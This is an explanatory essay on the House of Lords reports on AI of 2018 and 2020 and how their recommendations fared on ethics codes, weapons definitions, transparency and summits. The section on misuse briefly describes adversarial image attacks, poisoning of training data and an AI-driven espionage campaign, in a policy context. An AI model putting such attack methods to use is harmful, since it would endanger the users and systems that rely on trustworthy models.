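# The House of Lords reports on artificial intelligence of 2018 and 2020, and how their expectations fared

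## The 2018 inquiry and its case for ethical AI

In 2018 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, a report on how Britain should develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). Thirteen members of the Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the British Parliament, worked on the inquiry for about nine months. They mainly advised Britain to put ethics at the centre of its AI policy and try to lead other countries in doing so. In December 2020 the Liaison Committee, which oversees the other Lords committees, reported on how far the government had acted on this advice in *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency* (UK Parliament, *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report*, 2020).

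The two reports can be tested unusually well against later events. The 2018 report ends with 74 numbered conclusions and recommendations. Many name the body that should act, and a few set a deadline. The committee also took positions on broader questions, chiefly that superintelligent machines were a distraction from more immediate problems and that Britain did not yet need a general law on AI. More than eight years of events now bear on both positions.

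### The inquiry

A select committee is a group of members of one House that takes evidence on a subject and makes recommendations. It cannot change the law or spend public money. The government has undertaken to reply within two months where possible, according to UK Parliament's *Select Committees*, but ministers can reject everything in the report. The UK government published its formal response to this inquiry, *AI in the UK* (2018), on 28 June, a little over ten weeks after the committee's report.

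This committee was also temporary. According to UK Parliament's *Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence appointed by House of Lords* (2017), the Lords appointed it on 29 June 2017 for a single inquiry and required it to report by the end of March 2018. It ceased to exist when it published its report on 16 April 2018, according to UK Parliament. Its members later made speeches about the government's reply, but they could no longer question a minister about it as a committee.

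Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat and a partner in the law firm DLA Piper, chaired the committee. Several other members declared interests in technology companies, including Lord Hollick, a director of Honeywell, and Lord Levene, the chairman of General Dynamics UK. In July 2017 the committee invited anyone to submit written evidence of up to six sides of paper by 6 September (House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, *Call for evidence*, 2017). The questions in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence inquiry launched by House of Lords* included how AI would develop over the next 5, 10 and 20 years, and whether the excitement about it was warranted.

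The committee received 223 written submissions and heard 57 witnesses in 22 sessions between October and December 2017. The first panel included Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher known for his work on superintelligence. Later witnesses included computer scientists, journalists, lawyers, investors, company executives, doctors and ministers. Members visited DeepMind, the London AI company that Google owns, and spent a day in Cambridge with Microsoft's research laboratory, two start-ups and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a university institute. They also took a lesson in programming a neural network. The committee commissioned a history of British AI policy from a doctoral student but did little other research of its own. It based its findings mostly on testimony, much of it from people who sold AI or invested in it.

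The government was making policy on the same subject while the committee sat. In October 2017 the computer scientist Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti, who then ran the company BenevolentAI, delivered a review with 18 recommendations for growing the AI industry. In November the Industrial Strategy, a government plan to raise productivity, named AI and data as one of four "Grand Challenges". Ministers announced an industry-led AI Council, a Government Office for AI and an advisory Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. They also made the Alan Turing Institute, a data science centre founded in 2015, the national centre for AI research.

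Nicola Perrin of the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, had complained to the committee of "a proliferation of different bodies". The committee agreed, proposed no further ones, and directed much of its advice to those that ministers had just announced. Many of its recommendations therefore depended on organisations that barely existed. In January 2018 the government was still advertising for someone to chair an interim version of the Centre.

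The committee borrowed the Industrial Strategy's definition of AI as technologies that can perform tasks which would otherwise need human intelligence, such as recognising speech or translating languages. It added that current systems can usually learn or adapt. The committee wanted a definition that did not specify a method, because it thought machine learning might not always be the dominant one. It also distinguished "narrow" systems, built for particular tasks, from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities. Unless otherwise stated, "AI" in the 2018 report meant narrow AI.

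### The argument for ethical leadership

The case for ethics takes up eleven paragraphs near the end of the 2018 report and starts with foreign investment in AI. Nvidia, the American chip company, told the committee about a $5 billion investment by the government of the Chinese city of Tianjin, and an estimated $20–30 billion that Baidu and Google were putting into AI research. Microsoft said that in one year China and India had each produced 300,000 computer science graduates, and Britain 7,000. These figures came from companies with a stake in AI and do not measure the same thing, but the gap was so wide that better figures would hardly have changed the conclusion that Britain could not outspend the United States or China.

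The committee argued that vague talk of Britain "leading" in AI was "unrealistic and unhelpful". It said a middling country should choose a role that suited it. Canada, for example, was trying to draw its researchers back from the United States, and Germany was concentrating on AI for manufacturing. This advice seems sound, but the committee did not quite follow it, as it opened its own summary by placing Britain in a strong position to be "among the world leaders" in developing the technology.

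The 2018 report argued that Britain should be "a pioneer in ethical AI". It listed the country's strengths as its computer science and humanities departments, law firms, the BBC, long practice of diplomacy, and AI start-ups working close to financial technology firms. It ruled out the United States because the American administration appeared uninterested and a handful of companies dominated the field there. It ruled out China because the country showed little wish to limit what the state did with AI.

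This is the weakest part of the reasoning. The committee listed British strengths but did not compare them with those of other countries, such as Canada or Germany, so the list does not show that Britain had more of them. It also did not name the European Union among the rivals, although it had heard repeatedly about the European Parliament's interest in the subject and welcomed the EU's new data protection regulation as an answer to many of its witnesses' worries. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, an international professional body, was already writing ethical standards, and the largest American companies had formed the Partnership on AI to agree on good practice.

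The best precedent in the evidence was a successful British committee, led by Baroness Warnock, that worked out the ethics of in vitro fertilisation in the 1980s. Baroness Harding, a witness, credited it with settling public opinion and letting the country benefit from the technology. But Warnock's work led to an Act of Parliament and a statutory authority, and fertility clinics treat their patients in Britain, whereas an AI company can serve British customers from California.

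The last step concerned other governments. Researchers at the Leverhulme Centre had warned of an AI "arms race", in which countries hurry to build more capable systems and neglect safety and ethics. The committee thought Britain could help steer the world towards co-operation, partly by convening a global summit, but acknowledged that Britain's own choices would be "for naught" if everyone else went another way. Its main argument omitted a doubt recorded in the appendix on its Cambridge visit. According to that note, the researchers who discussed the arms race wanted a more collaborative approach but "were not optimistic about the possibility of international restrictions".

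Britain would have had to persuade companies as well as other governments. ORBIT, a British organisation that promotes responsible research in computing, told the committee that the leading technology companies "can easily change jurisdiction". The committee quoted the remark and replied, in effect, with a call for international co-operation. It could have added that a company that wants British customers has some reason to meet British expectations wherever its head office is. The strength of that reason depends on whether the company loses anything by ignoring those expectations, and Britain's reputation for ethical thinking does not ensure that it would.

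A small test came within seven months, at DeepMind. On their visit in September 2017, members had heard that the company had set up an independent panel to review its health work, to show its commitment to transparency. In November 2018 DeepMind announced that Google would absorb the health business and that the panel would close. Lord Hollick told the House, in the debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 19th November 2018* (2018), that members had also heard of an undertaking by Google to keep the business inside DeepMind and in London. The committee's published note of the visit mentions no such undertaking, so this part rests on his memory. This is a single case, but it concerned a company that had courted the committee, and Hollick concluded that "ultimate control now resides in the US". British law had more effect. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection,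 had found that DeepMind's deal for 1.6 million patient records at a London hospital broke the Data Protection Act.

### The AI code

The practical form of ethical leadership was to be a code of conduct for every sector of the economy. The committee offered five principles as a starting point, which UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018) put before the public on the day of publication:

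1. People should develop AI "for the common good and benefit of humanity".
2. It should work on "principles of intelligibility and fairness".
3. Nobody should use it to weaken the privacy of a person, family or community, or their rights over their data.
4. All citizens have a right to the education they need to "flourish mentally, emotionally and economically" alongside it.
5. Nobody should ever give it "the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings".

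Some of these principles are easier to apply to a company than others. A company could in principle show an inspector that it had respected people's privacy. It would be much harder to show that a product served the common good, and only the state can deliver the right to education, so a company that signed up to it would not be promising very much. The committee seems to have known that principles alone would not be enough. It wanted the full code to include concrete examples and checklists for the people who design and use AI systems.

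The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was to draw up the code "with a degree of urgency", with help from the AI Council and the Turing Institute. Companies and public bodies would choose whether to sign. Signatories would have to consider setting up an ethics board, and some sectors would have their own versions of the code under similar branding. An outside organisation, possibly the Centre itself, would monitor signatories, advise those that fell short and, in extreme cases, withdraw its seal of approval, which was meant to be a brand the public could trust. The code would have no statutory force at first but might later become the basis for legislation.

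A similar idea, the "kite mark", had come up during the DeepMind visit. This is the British term for a badge showing that a product meets an agreed standard. It was discussed there as a step towards industry-led regulation, and DeepMind was worried about premature regulation. The committee's scheme was stricter because it put someone from outside in charge of the badge.

The committee questioned whether companies would take a voluntary code seriously. It asked Timothy Lanfear of Nvidia how his company made sure that its staff knew and followed its ethical principles. He struggled to answer, explaining that "as a technologist it is not my core thinking". The committee concluded that without some mechanism such principles could turn into "a meaningless box-ticking exercise". Mike Lynch, a software entrepreneur, argued that voluntary measures could not work because nobody had yet agreed what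 was acceptable, and that only law would do.

Eileen Burbidge, a partner in the investment firm Passion Capital, replied that companies that had ethics boards and understood their own principles would attract more customers and partners than companies that did not. The committee agreed that ethics was good business, and added that some organisations were holding back from sharing data because they did not know what was allowed. Clear guidance would help with that, so a code could be useful even to a company with no special interest in ethics.

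Burbidge's argument is a weak answer to Lynch, though. It was a forecast with no figures to support it, and it assumes that the customer is the person at risk. Often the risk falls on someone else. An employer, for example, buys the software that sifts job applications, and the applicants have no say. Other evidence from the committee's inquiry tended to support Lynch. The committee described AdChoices, the advertising industry's voluntary scheme for telling people about targeted adverts, as "largely ineffective". The government's own ethical framework for data scientists had made little progress since ministers launched it with six principles in 2016. The record of these two schemes supported only one feature of the AI code, an outside overseer, but the committee merely suggested it in the text and left it out of the formal recommendation.

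### The other recommendations and the reception

Most of the 74 points concerned more ordinary matters. The committee wanted public bodies to open more of their records to researchers and small companies, and it urged the government and the competition authority to review how far big technology companies were monopolising data. It worried that unrepresentative data would reproduce existing prejudices in AI systems, and asked for public money to develop tools to detect this. It recommended more doctoral places, more visas for AI specialists and a growth fund for small firms. It declined to forecast how many jobs AI would destroy, because the estimates were speculative, and instead emphasised a national retraining scheme half funded by industry. The committee also wanted the National Health Service to have a framework for sharing patient data by the end of 2018 and digital records in consistent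 formats by 2022.

The technology trade association techUK, which had submitted evidence and hosted one of the committee's meetings, commended the report as "comprehensive and in depth". Lawyers were a little cooler. CMS's *AI in the UK* presented the five principles as a way of balancing benefits against risks. Bird & Bird's *Artificial Intelligence in the UK* remarked that the advice to support British business came "unsurprisingly", and highlighted the absence of a new regulator and the warning about tech giants. The trade site Artificial Lawyer, in *UK's House of Lords Publishes Landmark Report on AI Impact* (2018), found little in the report about the business of law.

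Some of the press misread the report, including Verdict, a business news site, which reported that the Lords wanted AI regulated "before it gets out of hand". The committee had advised against any general regulation for the time being. Lucy Ingham, in *The House of Lords AI Report*, thought the report could be a turning point for British AI if industry acted on it.

In the November debate, Lord Clement-Jones called the government's response "a mixed scorecard", according to the transcript at Parallel Parliament. Ministers had accepted that public trust needed an ethical approach and had appointed a chair for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Clement-Jones still did not know whether the Centre would have the money it needed or would produce a national ethical framework.

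## The December 2020 follow-up and what became of the recommendations

In 2018 the Lords had no procedure for following up the work of a committee that had closed. The Liaison Committee proposed one in July 2019, under which it would choose some past inquiries, hold new hearings on their recommendations and publish a report. The AI inquiry was the first to be followed up in this way, according to Wired-Gov's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence* (2020).

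### Who wrote the follow-up

Lord McFall of Alcluith, who chaired the Liaison Committee, sent the government a long list of questions in January 2020. Amanda Solloway, the science minister, answered in August, after the pandemic had begun, in a letter that covered subjects from rural broadband to weapons (Solloway, 2020). On 14 October the committee heard nine witnesses in one morning.

Five members of the 2018 committee joined the hearings: Clement-Jones, Lord Hollick, the Bishop of Oxford, Baroness Rock and Lord St John of Bletso. The House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2020) shows that these five asked all the questions in the session with ministers, and that McFall closed it by announcing that Clement-Jones and his members "will draft a report" for the Liaison Committee to agree. Their part was therefore larger than the Liaison Committee's *Decisions Document*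 (2020) suggests, which lists them as attending "for the oral evidence sessions only". In the UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), ministers mistakenly thanked the select committee for the Liaison Committee's report. The select committee had ceased to exist almost three years earlier.

The follow-up reviewed the government, so it was not quite a self-assessment. But the people judging how well others had followed the advice had given it themselves, and they had little reason to ask whether it had been good.

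They also had ties to the organisations they were discussing. The Bishop of Oxford declared his connection to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation at the hearing. He sat on its founding board for three years, as he told the House in a debate (Church in Parliament, *Bishop of Oxford speaks in a debate on artificial intelligence*, 2022). Seven of the nine witnesses worked for the government or held posts in public bodies under discussion, including Roger Taylor, who chaired the Centre, and Wendy Hall, who sat on the AI Council. The other two were Carly Kind of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, and the Oxford economist Daniel Susskind.

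These ties did not soften the report's treatment of ministers, but they may have made it kinder to the new bodies than their record deserved. About two years after the Centre acquired a chair, Solloway had written that it was "too early to make an assessment" of it. She counted one formal meeting of the AI Council, in September 2019, and one informal meeting, but elsewhere in the letter she mentioned another in March 2020. After that meeting, the council set its working groups aside to help with the pandemic. The Liaison Committee nevertheless commended the government for "establishing a considered range of bodies" and proposed giving the Centre more to do.

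### What it asked for

The committee complained mainly that nobody was coordinating AI policy properly, and said that coordination "must start at the top". It also thought there was now a "clear consensus" in favour of ethical AI, so the government should stop asking what the ethics were and work out how to build them into systems. The consensus was real at least on principles, since Britain had by then signed up to those of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and of the G20. It was also easy to reach, because signing did not oblige anyone to give up a product or a sale.

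The main new recommendations were these:

- The government should set up a Cabinet committee to direct AI policy and the use of data and technology by national and local government.
- That committee's first task should be to commission and approve a five-year AI strategy, which would consider whether the existing bodies and their remits were sufficient.
- The government should take "immediate steps" to appoint a Chief Data Officer, who would champion AI in the public service and see that officials used public data safely.
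- The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation should publish national standards in two frameworks, one for the ethical development of AI and one for its ethical use by policymakers and businesses.
- The Information Commissioner's Office should prepare a training course on AI and data for the staff of other regulators and roll it out by July 2021.

The committee also asked the AI Council to identify the industries most at risk from automation. It wanted faster work on data trusts, which would be independent bodies that decide how organisations could share data. The government had funded three pilots in 2019. Solloway reported that the lawyers involved had found trust law an unsuitable basis for a data trust.

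Ministers replied on 22 February 2021. They rejected almost none of the recommendations outright but promised very little. They named three senior digital officials in place of a Chief Data Officer. They said a working group of regulators would discuss the training course, which "may" follow, but gave no date. They were still considering the Centre's future functions. Parts of the reply were out of date. Ministers wrote that a visa for top researchers "will open on 20 February", but it had opened in February 2020.

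### An owner for AI policy

The 2018 committee had asked the Office for AI to write a national policy framework, and wanted it to be clear who in government was responsible for carrying it out. In their response that June, ministers said they expected the Office, the AI Council and the Centre to look after the subject collectively, according to Wired-Gov's *Government’s response to the Lords Select Committee AI report* (2018). They also had the AI Sector Deal, an agreement with industry and universities worth about £1 billion, but Clement-Jones told the House in November that it was "only a start towards a national policy framework" (Hansard, 2018).

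Solloway told the October 2020 hearing that she had asked for a grid of the arrangements "because I was not quite sure where everything sat cross-departmentally", and offered to share it. Baroness Rock asked whether there should be one minister for AI. Caroline Dinenage, the digital minister, did not think so, because other departments might then "slightly disengage". She gave the example of a strategy for carers that she had inherited as a health minister, which covered only her own department's concerns and improved once seven ministers from seven departments had signed it.

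This argument has some merit, because AI affects hospitals, schools and the army, and a junior minister in one department cannot give orders to the others. But Dinenage added that shared ownership worked if everyone got on, "which luckily Amanda and I do", and ministers change jobs often. Dinenage herself was in her sixth department. A Cabinet committee would have addressed her worry about disengagement by bringing the departments together under someone senior.

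The government did not create the central coordinating body the Lords had recommended. In their February 2021 reply, ministers said that two departments shared responsibility for AI and a third part of government handled government's own use of AI, and they presented this split as a strength. They published a National AI Strategy in September 2021, covering ten years rather than the five the Lords had requested. In the May 2022 debate, recorded in Hansard's *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report)* (2022), Clement-Jones called the strategy's objectives "absolutely spot on" but still wanted a mechanism for coordination and compliance at the highest level. Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay, replying for the government, agreed that there was "a huge amount more to do".

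Ministers later adopted something close to what Dinenage had argued against. In February 2023 they created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, moved AI policy into it and soon added AI to the title of one of its junior ministers. The government closed the AI Council in 2023, absorbed the Office for AI into the department as a policy directorate, and in February 2024 renamed the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. Kanishka Narayan, who took office in September 2025, appeared before the Joint Committee on Human Rights in 2026 as "Minister for AI". The government disbanded his department later that year.

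The Lords were right that AI policy needed an identifiable owner, and it had one for about three years. But the three new bodies they had relied on had all closed or lost their names within six years. By 2024, the AI Council no longer existed to act on the advice addressed to it in 2020.

### The AI code

This harmed the AI code most, because the Centre was supposed to write it. Gyimah and James (2018), the ministers for science and for digital, promised nothing definite in their covering letter of June 2018 and wrote that their focus was "on policy development at this stage".

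By 2020 the government had written a lot of guidance, mostly for its own officials. The Alan Turing Institute produced a guide to AI ethics and safety that ministers adopted as the official framework for the public sector, and departments also had guidelines for buying AI. The closest thing to the code in Solloway's letter was a code of conduct for data-driven health technology, which resembled the sector versions the Lords had imagined, but there was no seal of approval that companies could win or lose.

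At the October hearing Hollick asked whether an ethical framework for government, industry and academia should have the force of law. Dinenage replied that existing legal instruments were "sufficient for now", citing data protection and equality law. The Liaison Committee then asked for national standards from the Centre and did not mention the AI code in any of its seventeen numbered conclusions. Standards would have been more useful to an engineer than the five principles, because they would set out what to do in practice. But the committee named nobody to check that companies followed the standards.

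In their February 2021 reply, ministers effectively refused. They listed the Centre's planned functions as monitoring AI, working with partners and testing possible interventions, but did not include writing national standards. In 2022 Clement-Jones was urging them to give the Centre a statutory basis and was looking to a new standards hub at the Turing Institute to do some of the work.

The AI code never appeared. It is hard to know how much Britain lost, because the code might have had no outside inspector. At least one member of the 2018 committee, Lord Holmes of Richmond, has since abandoned the voluntary approach. In June 2026 he called for a "cross-sector, principles-based, outcomes-focused" AI bill (Hansard, 2026).

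### The definition of an autonomous weapon

The 2018 committee made an unusually precise request about weapons. The Ministry of Defence (MoD) defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and the committee wanted a definition that was the same as or similar to those used by other countries within eight months, by December 2018.

The British definition of an autonomous weapon covered practically nothing that an army could buy in 2018, mainly because it required a weapon to understand "higher-level intent", which none could do. Suppose an army releases a drone to look for enemy radar. The drone recognises a radar signal, picks a target and dives on it without human approval. The United States would call this an autonomous weapon, because once activated it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Under the British definition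 it was merely automated, because it matches a signal to a stored pattern and does not understand why the commander wants the radar destroyed, or whether destroying it still makes sense.

*Lords AI committee*, a comment by the British disarmament group Article 36, placed the definition of autonomous weapons "in the realm of science fiction". A government using that definition could truthfully promise never to build autonomous weapons and still buy weapons that chose their own targets. The 2018 committee had seen this danger and warned of an "ill-considered drift into increasingly autonomous weaponry". Language models can now act on quite general instructions, so the definition is less far-fetched than it was. It would still be the wrong test, because a weapon can choose whom to kill without understanding anybody's intentions.

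The Ministry of Defence rejected the Lords' recommendation within about two weeks. In *Autonomous Weapons* (2018), it said it had "no plans to change the definition" and pointed out that a United Nations group was still discussing the matter. The June response relied on the same distinction between automated and autonomous weapons, which Clement-Jones told the House "no other country shares". The ministry briefly seemed to soften its position. Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) found "some welcome flexibility" in a military concept note of that summer and gave the Lords part of the credit. But two years later Solloway repeated that there was no common international standard to align with, and that Britain did not intend to change its definition.

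This was a poor reason, because the Lords had asked for a definition similar to those of other countries, and Britain could have adopted one without waiting for every state to agree. The government's reply of February 2021 contained a table of definitions that undermined its case. In it, the United States, the Non-Aligned Movement and the International Committee of the Red Cross all described a weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Only France had a much stricter criterion, a total absence of human supervision, so the Lords had exaggerated a little in writing of "the rest of the world".

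The Liaison Committee had asked for alignment again in December 2020, as the first priority of a military AI centre that the prime minister had just announced. Six months after declining to change its definition, the government had none for weapons, and the British entry in the table read "No operative definition". It had, however, accepted NATO's general definitions of "automated" and "autonomous" systems, which do not require any grasp of higher-level intent. The Lords had therefore got part of what they wanted, since the government had dropped that requirement but had not replaced it. PoliticsHome's *Government must resolve AI ethical issues in the Integrated Review* found the gap extraordinary, since NATO had already defined autonomy, the most difficult part.

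The government moved a little further in 2022, when it published its Defence AI Strategy. According to Article 36's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*, it declared it unacceptable for a weapon to find, choose and strike its targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". This position at least concerns the human role in an attack rather than the machine's ability to understand, but it leaves open how much involvement a given context requires.

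Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, reminded the House in May 2022 that the 2018 committee had lacked the capacity to examine these weapons fully and had thought they deserved their own inquiry. The Lords set one up in January 2023. UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* reports that its members were surprised to find that Britain had no operational definition of them and asked the government to adopt one. The government declined in February 2024, arguing that the debate was happening "at the worst possible time", given Russia's action in Ukraine. *Proceed in Harmony* (2024), by Drone Wars, a group critical of military drones, treated that claim with open disbelief.

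A more plausible reason for the reluctance is that any treaty restricting autonomous weapons would have to begin by defining them, and Britain had "firmly set its face" against legal limits in the UN talks, as Clement-Jones put it in 2022. By late 2026 the ministry had shown no sign of changing its mind.

### Telling people about automated decisions

The 2018 committee wanted industry, through the AI Council, to set up a voluntary scheme for telling consumers when AI was making significant or sensitive decisions about them. In November 2018, Clement-Jones reported that the Department of Health had given "only qualified acceptance" of the need for transparency. The AI Council formed working groups on data, on skills and diversity, and on narratives and perception. Dinenage described the narratives group's job as getting the narrative about AI right, which is different from telling individual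 consumers when AI has made a decision about them, such as refusing a loan.

By 2020 the Lords had changed their request, perhaps without noticing how much. They now asked the government to take "active steps" to explain to the general public how AI used their personal data, rather than asking companies to notify people. General understanding is useful, but even an applicant who understands AI cannot challenge a decision without knowing that a machine made it.

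Ministers replied in 2021 with research on the public's vocabulary for data and a plan for media literacy. They also said the Government Digital Service would explore how to make public-sector algorithms more transparent. That work led to a standard form on which public bodies describe the tools they use. Clement-Jones complained in 2022 that nobody enforced the standard, that there was barely a public register, and that the Home Office was "still a law unto itself". The government made the standard compulsory for central departments in 2024. Anyone can now look up a tool that a department has recorded, but the department does not have to notify each person it affects.

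The voluntary scheme for private companies never came about, but data protection law does part of what it was meant to do. An organisation must tell people about significant decisions it makes about them by wholly automated means. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 kept that safeguard while allowing such decisions in more circumstances. The duty does not apply when a person is meaningfully involved in the decision, so an employer whose software ranks candidates for a manager to choose from may be exempt.

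### Reports to Parliament

The 2018 committee also wanted annual reports to Parliament on the progress of AI policy. In their covering letter, Gyimah and James offered a debate, which the House held that November, but the government did not begin regular reporting. One of McFall's questions was how Parliament would hear about the results of the £200 million that UK Research and Innovation, the public research funder, was spending on training AI specialists. Solloway answered that the funder could supply the information "upon request" but did not include such updates in its routine reporting.

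The Liaison Committee did not renew the request in its conclusions, and ministers did not raise it in their reply. The follow-up was itself a kind of progress report, but the Lords had to produce it themselves. They did not debate it until 25 May 2022, seventeen months after its publication, fifteen months after the government's reply and eight months after the National AI Strategy appeared.

The Lords have never set up a permanent committee on AI, which could have demanded regular accounts from ministers. In January 2026 Lord Pitkeathley of Camden Town asked how the government was preparing for rapid advances in AI, and whether departments could work more closely with members "in the absence of a specialist AI committee this year" (Hansard, 2026). Lord Leong, the minister, began his answer with the work of the AI Security Institute, a government body set up after both reports came out.

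## Advanced AI and security: what the Lords expected and what followed

The AI Security Institute tests the most capable AI models, partly to find out whether people could lose control of them. The 2018 committee did not recommend such testing. It had confined its inquiry to narrow AI, so it wrote only a few sentences about more advanced AI, and some of the views in them were its witnesses'.

### Superintelligence and deep learning

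The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence said there had been "little to no progress" towards AGI, supporting this only with a footnote to written evidence from the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge. It wrote in its summary that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality", and that the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". It also thought the excitement about AI was unlikely to last indefinitely. Researchers had twice promised too much and gone through an "AI winter" of disappointment, but the committee expected investment to hold up better this time because companies were already selling products that used AI.

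Witnesses told the committee that superintelligence was a remote threat and distracted people from nearer ones. The committee attributed this claim to people who researched or developed AI, and cited the technology writer John Naughton and the AI researcher Toby Walsh. Witnesses of this kind also wanted the public to hear a more positive account of AI, because they feared a backlash like the one against genetically modified crops. They knew the subject well, but some of them had a reason to play down its more frightening side. The committee did not adopt their claim as a formal conclusion, but its summary comes so close to doing so that the difference is mostly one of tone. Neither passage cites Nick Bostrom, who had appeared on the first panel, though the committee cited him elsewhere on the point that no AI system had common sense.

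Clement-Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)*, told the House that the committee was "certainly not of the school of Elon Musk", who had warned that AI could threaten humanity, but was not blindly optimistic either. He said the evidence had persuaded members that the risks could be avoided or reduced.

The committee's other technical judgement was about deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Deep learning was behind most of the recent progress in AI, but several witnesses doubted that progress could continue at the same rate. The method needed a lot of data and computing power, and chips were no longer getting cheaper as quickly. A system trained for one task also usually had to start again on another. The Foundation for Responsible Robotics thought progress might "plateau" once researchers had made the easiest advances. The committee also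 cited a magazine article that reported a warning by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the method, that the deep learning revolution might be coming to an end. Other witnesses were more hopeful and pointed to chips designed especially for AI.

The committee concluded that the focus on deep learning might be drawing attention away from research that "could contribute to the next big advances in the field", and asked the government and universities to support a wider range of methods. In reply, the UK Government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee’s Report* (2018) gave the size of the government's funding package and did not mention deep learning.

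The next big advances came from deep learning. Google researchers had published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in June 2017, the month the Lords appointed the committee. The recommendation was still defensible, because companies were already paying for deep learning, so public money could do more elsewhere, and the committee had heard that neural networks were unfashionable for decades before they succeeded. But a reader who relied on this part of the report would not have expected the advances of the next five years. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI systems, which were improving faster than he had expected.

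By the time of the 2020 follow-up, there was some sign of more general AI systems. In June 2020, OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model that could attempt many tasks it had not been specifically trained to do. The main conclusions that UK Parliament announced that December did not cover such systems.

Progress since then has been fast. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. In March 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a reasoning test on which leading models scored under 1%, although people could solve every part of it. By November,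 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard version, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. A system that still fails most freelance jobs does not have the full range of human abilities, which was the committee's test for AGI, but progress towards it can no longer be described as little or none.

### The warnings about misuse

The committee did much better on security. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, told it about spear phishing, in which a criminal writes an email to deceive one particular person. This used to take a lot of work for each victim, but AI could do the research and the writing, so that one criminal could attack thousands of people. NCC Group, a cybersecurity company, thought it "inevitable" that attackers would use AI once doing so was profitable.

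Witnesses also described attacks on AI systems themselves. An attacker could make an image recognition system mistake one object for another by altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice. The committee noted that most of these tricks failed if the picture was turned or enlarged a little, but that researchers were starting to develop more robust ones. An attacker could also corrupt a system's training data, for example by adding malicious files labelled as harmless to the data used to train a virus scanner. NCC Group warned that the corrupted data might be very hard to find afterwards.

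The government's interim cyber security science strategy, published in December 2017, mentioned the opportunities of AI but none of these risks. The committee said it was surprised, and asked for the final version to cover both and for research on protecting datasets from sabotage. The government welcomed the advice and said the digital department would "consider" it. The committee also wanted research funders to turn down applicants who had not thought about how others might misuse their work. The national funder agreed in principle, but replied that its reviews already dealt with ethics. Researchers in Cambridge had gone further and suggested that about 1% of work on risky applications should stay unpublished, but the committee did not take this up.

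These warnings have largely proved correct, though the committee underestimated what AI would do. It had imagined AI writing deceptive emails. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign in which AI also did much of the breaking in. Clement-Jones (2026), in *AI Systems*, called it the first documented large-scale espionage campaign to use agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out long tasks by themselves.

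The government now treats the subject as urgent. In *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, Jarvis (2026) asked AI companies to join the government in a "generational endeavour" on cyber defence. In June 2026 Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered a question about data poisoning by pointing to the AI Security Institute's work on the most advanced systems. A day later Murray (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported that Britain had helped write an international standard, EN 304 223, which sets minimum security requirements for those who develop or deploy AI. The standard is close to the guidance the Lords had asked for about eight years earlier.

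The committee also warned of an arms race, which it pictured as mainly between countries. It quoted the Cambridge researchers and Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". Several witnesses thought China was gaining an advantage because it worried less about privacy. The competition that followed has been between companies, most of them American, at least as much as between countries. A treaty between governments would restrain those companies only if their own governments enforced it.

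### The summit the Lords wanted and the one at Bletchley

The committee proposed to counter the arms race with a global summit in London by the end of 2019, which would produce a common framework for the ethical development and use of AI. All interested countries were to attend, along with large and small companies, academics and civil society, "on as equal a footing as possible".

Ministers answered with two paragraphs about their new AI bodies and the Sector Deal, but did not mention a summit. Henley (2018), replying to the Lords debate that November in *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)*, did not mention one either, and the deadline for the summit passed.

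Britain did hold a summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. By then ChatGPT had made language models famous, and several leading researchers had publicly compared the danger from AI to that from pandemics and nuclear war. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, chose frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, as the subject. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration. They recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from these models, through misuse or loss of control, and promised to study the risks together. The declaration also mentioned fairness, bias and privacy, but it contained no common ethical framework and was not binding.

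The guest list was also narrower than the Lords had imagined. The large AI companies were prominent, and the organisers invited few civil society groups. More than a hundred organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress, complained in an open letter that the people most affected by AI had been left out. This was partly deliberate, because a smaller meeting on one subject is more likely to reach agreement. On the second day, several governments and companies agreed that governments should help test new models before release, but China did not join them.

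The Lords can claim credit for the idea that Britain could bring rival powers together to talk about AI, which many people would have doubted in 2018. But the summit Britain held was not really the one they had proposed, since it came almost four years late and was about a danger they had set aside. The Paris summit in February 2025 was closer to their purpose. About sixty countries signed a statement on inclusive and ethical AI, but Britain refused. The government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address national security.

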